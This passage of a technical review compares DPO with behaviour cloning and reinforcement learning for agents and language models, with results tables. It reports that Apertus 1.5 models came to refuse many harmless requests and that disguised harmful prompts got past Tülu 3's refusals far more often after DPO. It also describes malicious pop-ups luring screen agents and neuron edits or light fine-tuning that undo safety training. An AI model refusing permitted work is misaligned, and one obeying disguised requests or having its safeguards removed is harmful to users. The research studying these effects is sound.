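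DPO evidently did not need a separate cloning stage here. The untuned model could already search and answer in the required form, and it generated both actions in each preference pair. DPO probably depends on the starting policy behaving sensibly, however it learned to do so.

These agents were trained on one set of general questions and also tested on two others. The complete system did better on unfamiliar questions than agents trained with reinforcement learning on final answers alone. But it also used a second model to choose among ten candidate actions at every step, so the gain can't be attributed to DPO alone. Unfamiliar questions are also a weaker test of stability than a search engine that fails or returns misleading pages.

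### Comparing actions from a restored situation

Training on preference pairs for single actions can severely harm an agent's performance if the labels are poor. Song and colleagues tried such pairs in the online shop, judging each action by the final reward of the attempt. With the same settings as ETO, the agent's reward fell to 8.3, compared with 63.1 for the clone. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, still slightly below the clone. The researchers suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of a single action.

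In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model by behaviour cloning on 30,395 successful trajectories, then had it attempt tasks in simulated software. At selected points they restored the exact state of the software, sampled alternative actions, and had the model finish each attempt by always taking its most likely output. A program checked the results, and whenever one action led to success and another to failure, the two became a preference pair. They then refined the model on the resulting 1,150 pairs with ordinary DPO.

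Cloning brought most of the improvement, raising the average score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 30.4 to 60.6. DPO then raised it to 62.8, and added 3.1 and 3.4 points on two other benchmarks.

BFCL's categories also give a rough measure of robustness, because three of them make the basic tasks harder in particular ways.

| Type of task | After cloning | After DPO | Gap to basic tasks after cloning | Gap after DPO |
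|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5 | 72.5 | – | – |
| Long context | 61.0 | 62.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| A needed tool is missing | 63.0 | 61.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| The request lacks a needed detail | 47.0 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 17.5 |

DPO helped a great deal when the request was incomplete, but not when a tool was missing. The differences of 1 or 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The gain of 8 points is less likely to be, and it came in the category where the behaviour-cloned model was weakest.

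### Disturbances that the preference studies leave out

The tests of Agentic-DPO mostly altered tool interfaces, which is among the milder disturbances an agent may meet. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), several models succeeded on average 97.9% of the time in normal conditions and 91.8% with altered tool interfaces. Their average success fell to 77.3% with perturbed user requests, 68.8% with problems in the running environment and 45.5% with altered tool outputs. An agent that copes with a renamed tool may still fail when the tool returns a damaged result, and preference pairs built from clean expert trajectories contain no such results.

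The size of a change to an agent's tools poorly predicts how much it harms performance. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing tool descriptions harmed the model Hunyuan-3-High more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, each of which lowered its score by only about 5 points. Shortening descriptions had barely affected the refined Qwen model, but an agent has more reason to make mistakes when a description is different than when it is brief.

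DPO does not always make agents robust. *LaSM* (2025), a study of agents that operate screens, found that a model refined with DPO did poorly when malicious pop-ups appeared. The text in these pop-ups often resembled the user's task, and the model treated the pop-ups as legitimate things to click. A preference for task-related buttons helps on a normal screen, but an attacker can exploit it.

One remedy is to train agents with disturbances present. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) describes ten GRPO training runs on each of two phone-operating agents, with a single kind of disturbance in each run. The agents improved on ordinary tasks by about 6% on average, much as they did with undisturbed training. Their gains under disturbance varied with the type of disturbance, and were notable where some training attempts succeeded despite it. DPO on successes and failures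 would also need some attempts to succeed, because otherwise there is no chosen trajectory.

Reinforcement learning in ordinary conditions is not a reliable substitute. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models with SFT, GRPO, or SFT followed by GRPO. SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings when training and test data came from the same source. When the sources differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was less than one point. SFT followed by GRPO was rarely best in either comparison. They did not test DPO, but the results are a reason not to assume that a second stage improves transfer.

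Changes to an agent's weights can harm its performance more than changes to its surroundings. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning in the online shop, where it succeeded 57% of the time. Developers often compress models to cut running costs. Storing this model's weights with 6 bits each lowered its success rate to 45%, and removing a fifth of the channels in its feed-forward layers lowered it to 2%.

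The researchers then added random noise to these channels during training, with less noise on the channels that affected performance most. This raised success to 60% without compression, 56% with 6-bit weights and 12% with a fifth of the channels removed. Equal noise on all channels made the agent worse in all three conditions. They did not test a cloned agent or one refined with DPO, so it remains unknown whether training against a frozen reference affects how much performance an agent loses when compressed.

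## Evidence from language models that answer in text

DPO is derived for problems with a single decision, such as a chatbot's answer to one prompt, so it should work best here. Language models also allow unusually clean comparisons between training stages, because some developers publish the model from every stage.

### DPO in open training recipes

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 base models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in three stages. The first stage was SFT, and the second was DPO on pairs that compared the SFT model's answers with those of other models. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct.

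*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also used direct preference optimisation after behaviour cloning, but built many of its preference pairs without a judge. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations but only about 200,000 pairs.

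DPO does not always come at the same point in training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of several open models, including Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model released in October 2026, in which DPO comes after reinforcement learning. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, used online DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model, then a short final stage to train it to follow a published charter of principles. They used offline DPO and then online DPO for the 70-billion-parameter model. Other developers leave DPO out. The eight stages described in *Rufus-Air* (2026) run from SFT through several kinds of reinforcement learning to RLHF.

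The table shows how many percentage points DPO added to average test scores. The developers did not look at the held-out tests while choosing their data and settings.

| Model | Stage before DPO | Gain from DPO, development tests | Gain from DPO, held-out tests | Gain from the next stage, development tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Cloning | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Cloning | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
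| Olmo 3 7B Think | Cloning | 2.6 | – | 1.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Reinforcement learning | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9 | 0.7 | – |

DPO raised every average score, and by more than the stage after it. Which stage helped more depended on the task, though. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that answers without a reasoning trace, DPO raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 8.2% to 23.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9%.

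Ettinger and colleagues also ran the baseline that GRAPE lacked. They took a cloned model that averaged 70.3 on ten tests and trained it further by cloning the chosen answers from the preference data. Its average fell to 64.5, and it got worse on every test. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's answers, raised the average to 72.9, so extra cloning can't explain the gain. The researchers suspect that the chosen answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen, so copying them made it worse, while the contrast with much worse answers still taught it something useful. But the score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, fell from 79.7 to 75.2 under DPO.

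Xu and colleagues found a large difference between offline and online DPO on the same kind of instruction. Both methods started from the same cloned checkpoint, which scored 80.2 on IFEval. Offline DPO left the score at 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked whether answers followed the instructions reached 85.8, so online DPO matched it using only a judge's opinion of the answers.

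Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle. Running a round of offline DPO first fixed this. That round used a $\beta$ of 25, but its loss divided each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For a 250-token answer, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.1 in ordinary DPO.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The held-out columns give the first evidence on unfamiliar tasks, and it is mixed. Most of Apertus 1.5 70B's improvement did not carry over to the held-out tests, whereas Tülu 3 70B improved more on them than on the development tests. Part of the Apertus shortfall may come from the choice of tests, because only its development suite includes chat and tool use, where DPO helped most.

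Individual skills in Tülu 3 are easier to compare, because each has one familiar and one unfamiliar test.

| Skill | 8B, familiar | 8B, unfamiliar | 70B, familiar | 70B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Following exact instructions | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Programming | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |

DPO's large gains in mathematics almost disappeared on a second set of problems. In the smaller model, its gain in following exact instructions mostly held on a second test, even though that test used 52 kinds of constraint that were not in the first. The programming gain was only 16 more problems solved out of 148.

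DPO had similarly uneven effects on the Olmo 3 models. On IFBench, another test of unfamiliar constraints, it raised the scores of the two models that answer directly by 1.9 and 6.6 points, but lowered the scores of the two reasoning models by 1.7 and 2.6. Reinforcement learning after DPO improved all four models' scores.

An older and better-known claim, about reinforcement learning rather than DPO, is that SFT memorises its training distribution while reinforcement learning generalises to unfamiliar tasks. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) summarise the claim this way in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* and trace it to Kirk and co-authors (2023) and Chu and co-authors (2025). Chu and co-authors compared the two methods at the end of cloning, and Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison at many points during it.

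One of their tasks was a card game in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. From 5, 4, 10 and 7, for instance, it can write $(7-5)\times 10+4$. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar version. The cloned model's accuracy on the unfamiliar version peaked early and then declined, while its accuracy on the familiar version kept rising and its test loss kept falling. A developer who tracked only the last two measures, as is usual, would have missed the decline.

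Reinforcement learning with PPO then restored much of the lost accuracy but rarely raised it above the early peak. PPO also worked only from a middle range of checkpoints, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems. Outside that range, nearly all attempts had the same outcome, so PPO had little to learn from.

The pattern held on broader tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.3 on six unfamiliar benchmarks at its best cloned checkpoint, 51.1 at the end of cloning, and 54.6 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The averages for a 3-billion-parameter model were 46.4, 42.0 and 43.6. The comparison slightly favours cloning, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its score on the unfamiliar tests, which a developer can't normally do.

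Jin and colleagues used PPO and two related online methods, but not DPO. Their explanation gives some reason to doubt that offline DPO would do as well. Many card problems have several correct solutions, and cloning penalises every solution except the recorded one. A program that checks answers can reward any correct solution, but a stored preference pair provides no information about correct solutions outside the pair.

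The finding still matters for DPO, because the cloned checkpoint usually becomes the reference. If a developer clones past the peak, DPO keeps the refined policy close to a checkpoint that has already lost some of its broader skill. This is a reason to avoid too much cloning before DPO, as well as the too little cloning that Sharifullin and colleagues warned against.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, report a controlled comparison that does use DPO, on models that answer questions about images. They count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning and use it for their main experiments. They joined language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to image encoders of various sizes and trained the combined models on 3.2 million examples. They then refined each model on 20,000 further examples, either by cloning the chosen answers or by DPO on pairs of chosen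 and rejected answers.

DPO's advantage over further cloning was larger on tasks that relied more on the image. With one encoder, DPO led by 4.2 points on reading charts and text in images, by 2.4 on other visual tasks, and by about 0.3 on questions that mostly require scientific or mathematical knowledge. DPO also needed far less data. It averaged 60.4 with 3,000 examples, while cloning averaged 59.5 with 40,000. Each DPO example contains two answers instead of one, but cloning still used more than six times as many answers.

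The researchers then detached the image encoders and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Encoders from the DPO models were nearly 2 points more accurate than those from the cloned models. Object recognition was not the task of the refinement stage, so DPO had improved something general about how the network represents images. This is the best evidence in this section that a preference loss can help beyond its own training task, though the test used only clean photographs.

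### Reworded and disguised prompts

There is little evidence on harmless rewording of prompts. The closest to a direct test is a side result from Lambert and colleagues, who tried two prompt formats on the same mathematics problems before choosing one for their held-out tests. One format showed worked examples, and the other explained the task in words. They tried both on the cloned and DPO versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from an earlier recipe.

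| Model | Worked examples | Explanation in words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recipe, cloned | 21.7 | 13.6 | −8.1 |
| Earlier recipe, DPO | 18.6 | 14.5 | −4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.0 | 45.9 | +27.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 19.3 | 45.3 | +26.0 |

DPO halved the loss from switching formats, but mainly because the refined model did worse in the first format. In the second format, it led by less than a point. For the Gemma models, preference training mattered much less than the prompt. Their scores more than doubled with the new format, and SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, barely changed this gain.

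The results for Apertus 1.5 are more encouraging. Users can ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, but Xu and colleagues switched this mode off throughout DPO. DPO still raised average scores in that mode by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. The rate of degenerate outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% and from 10.6% to 3.3%, respectively.

Hostile prompts are a more extreme kind of rewording. They may surround a harmful request with text meant to talk the model out of refusing, but the model should still refuse. Lambert and colleagues measured how often their models refused 321 plain harmful requests and 300 disguised prompts built from the same source. The robustness gap is the difference between the two refusal rates.

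| Model and stage | Plain requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, cloned | 98.4 | 88.3 | 10.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 94.4 | 69.7 | 24.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 94.7 | 62.0 | 32.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B, cloned | 98.8 | 93.7 | 5.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | 97.8 | 69.0 | 28.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 97.8 | 67.7 | 30.1 |

DPO made both models much more vulnerable to adversarial prompts but hardly changed how often they refused plainly worded harmful requests. Refusals fell by 19 and 25 points on one set of 300 adversarial prompts, which is too much to be due to chance, and by 2 to 9 points on two other sets. The models also did better on a test that includes harmless requests that look dangerous, so the preference data may have made them more likely to answer in general.

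Other recipes did not repeat this loss. In Olmo 3, an overall safety score rose by up to 2 points after DPO in three models and fell by 3 in the fourth. In Apertus 1.5, the preference and charter stages instead made the models refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. DPO evidently makes a model refuse more or less often depending on which the preference pairs favour, and a model that behaves well on plain requests may not do so on disguised ones.

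### What later training undoes

Developers often train a model further after DPO, so the refined behaviour has to persist as the weights change. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same kind of reinforcement learning on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained only by behaviour cloning and one also refined with DPO. The DPO version led by an average of 2.6 points before this training and 2.2 points after 1,000 steps. These are single runs, but they suggest that the model kept most of what it had learned from DPO.

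The quality of ordinary conversation was less durable. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores at successive stages of Olmo 3.

| Olmo 3 model | Cloned | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 7B, direct answers | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B, direct answers | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B, reasoning | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B, reasoning, longer training | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

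In the last row, reinforcement learning ran for 2,300 steps instead of 750 and erased the whole gain from DPO. A gain in recalling facts about obscure subjects also disappeared, while the model improved greatly at mathematics and at following exact instructions. The reinforcement learning objective had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the DPO checkpoint. Later training seems to erode abilities it doesn't reward. Training on exact instructions alone also lowered the conversation score of a 7-billion-parameter model, while training on a mixture of tasks preserved it.

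In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO changes inside the network. They used it to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, write less abusive text. They skipped the cloning stage and used the original model as the reference. For each of 24,576 openings from Wikipedia, they paired an ordinary continuation with a toxic one. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little damage to the model's general language ability.

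The researchers had already located neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the network's running representation of the text. DPO left the toxic patterns almost unchanged and hardly changed any other weight. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the representation so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly, which let the model avoid its old behaviour while remaining capable of it.

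To confirm this, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and text quality stayed the same. They suspect that the KL constraint kept the changes small and widely spread. If so, the constraint preserves a clone's faults along with its skills.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels those neurons had after DPO. If lower activity in these neurons were the main cause of DPO's effect, this change alone should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity. It produced only 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in the other two.

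The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers. Just over half of them came to push the text away from toxicity and the others towards it, so the net effect was modest. Some of the helpful neurons promoted the opposite of toxic language, which the earlier explanation had left out. When the researchers copied the activity of all the helpful neurons, toxicity fell to about DPO's level or below in every model.

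The weights again barely moved, so the other half of the original finding still holds. But the correction makes it harder to generalise from the easy reversal. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity by editing a handful of neurons in the model where such neurons matter most, and Yang and colleagues did not try the same edit on the larger models.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also reverse safety training. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 examples were enough. That figure applies to aligned models in general, so it doesn't show whether refusals learned from preference pairs are more or less durable than those learned by cloning. A direct test would fine-tune a cloned model and its DPO version on the same harmless data, and count how many refusals each keeps.
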